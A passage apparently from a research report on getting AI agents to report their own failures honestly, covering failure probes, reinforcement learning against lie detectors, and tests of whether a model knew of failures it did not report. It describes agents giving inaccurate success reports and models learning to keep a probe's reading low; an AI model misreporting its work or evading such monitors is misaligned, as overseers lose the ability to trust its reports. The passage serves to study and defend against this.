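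The two results are compatible. Xi and colleagues used the probe once, to label existing responses, and their training never rewarded a lower reading. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a response that kept the reading low could receive more reward than a truthful one. Developers who want to teach an agent to report its failure signal should therefore use Xi and colleagues' approach, and keep a second probe out of training to check whether the signal is still there.

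Reinforcement learning against today's failure probes would be especially risky, because these probes are much weaker than the detectors that produced honest models. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 for separating failures from successes on the same task would catch about 23% of failures while flagging 10% of successes, assuming the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width.

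### Did the model know all along?

When a little honesty training makes a model admit its failures, we can conclude that the model knew about them and had been holding back if the training data couldn't have supplied the answer. In Wang and colleagues' setting with the encrypted instruction, the model had to understand the instruction to follow it, and the honesty training didn't mention it. With their best combination of training and prompting, the model answered honestly about 80% of the time, so it must have had the information already.

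The inference is weaker for success reports, because an agent can make fewer false claims simply by claiming less, without knowing anything new about its work. Developers therefore need to measure how often the agent warns users about repairs that actually work, as well as how often it admits failures.

Training can also teach a judgment that the model didn't make before, even when the rapid improvement looks like a release of hidden knowledge. The AUROC of Cacioli's model rose from near chance to 0.774 after three passes through 2,000 examples. Training on shuffled targets had no such effect, so the model needed the real targets to learn which questions deserved low confidence. It may have learned to read its own internal state, or to recognize the kinds of question that had received low targets. A probe trained on labeled activations raises the same doubt (Section 3).

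An agent may also work out the answer only when someone asks for it. If honesty training teaches the invoice agent to reread its log before reporting, the agent might notice the missing test for the first time. Its report before the training would have been careless rather than dishonest, and the training would still be worthwhile.

To tell these possibilities apart, developers could train the agent on honest reports about unrelated work, so that it learns nothing about which repairs fail. They could then compare its reports on failed and successful attempts at the same repair, without letting it run new tests or reason at length. As in Section 5, a second model should judge the same transcripts after the same training. If only the agent improves, it probably had access to information about its run that it hadn't been reporting. If both improve, the transcripts probably contained enough information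 to judge the repairs. If neither improves but a probe can distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, more reward for honesty is unlikely to help, and the user would be better off seeing the probe's score.
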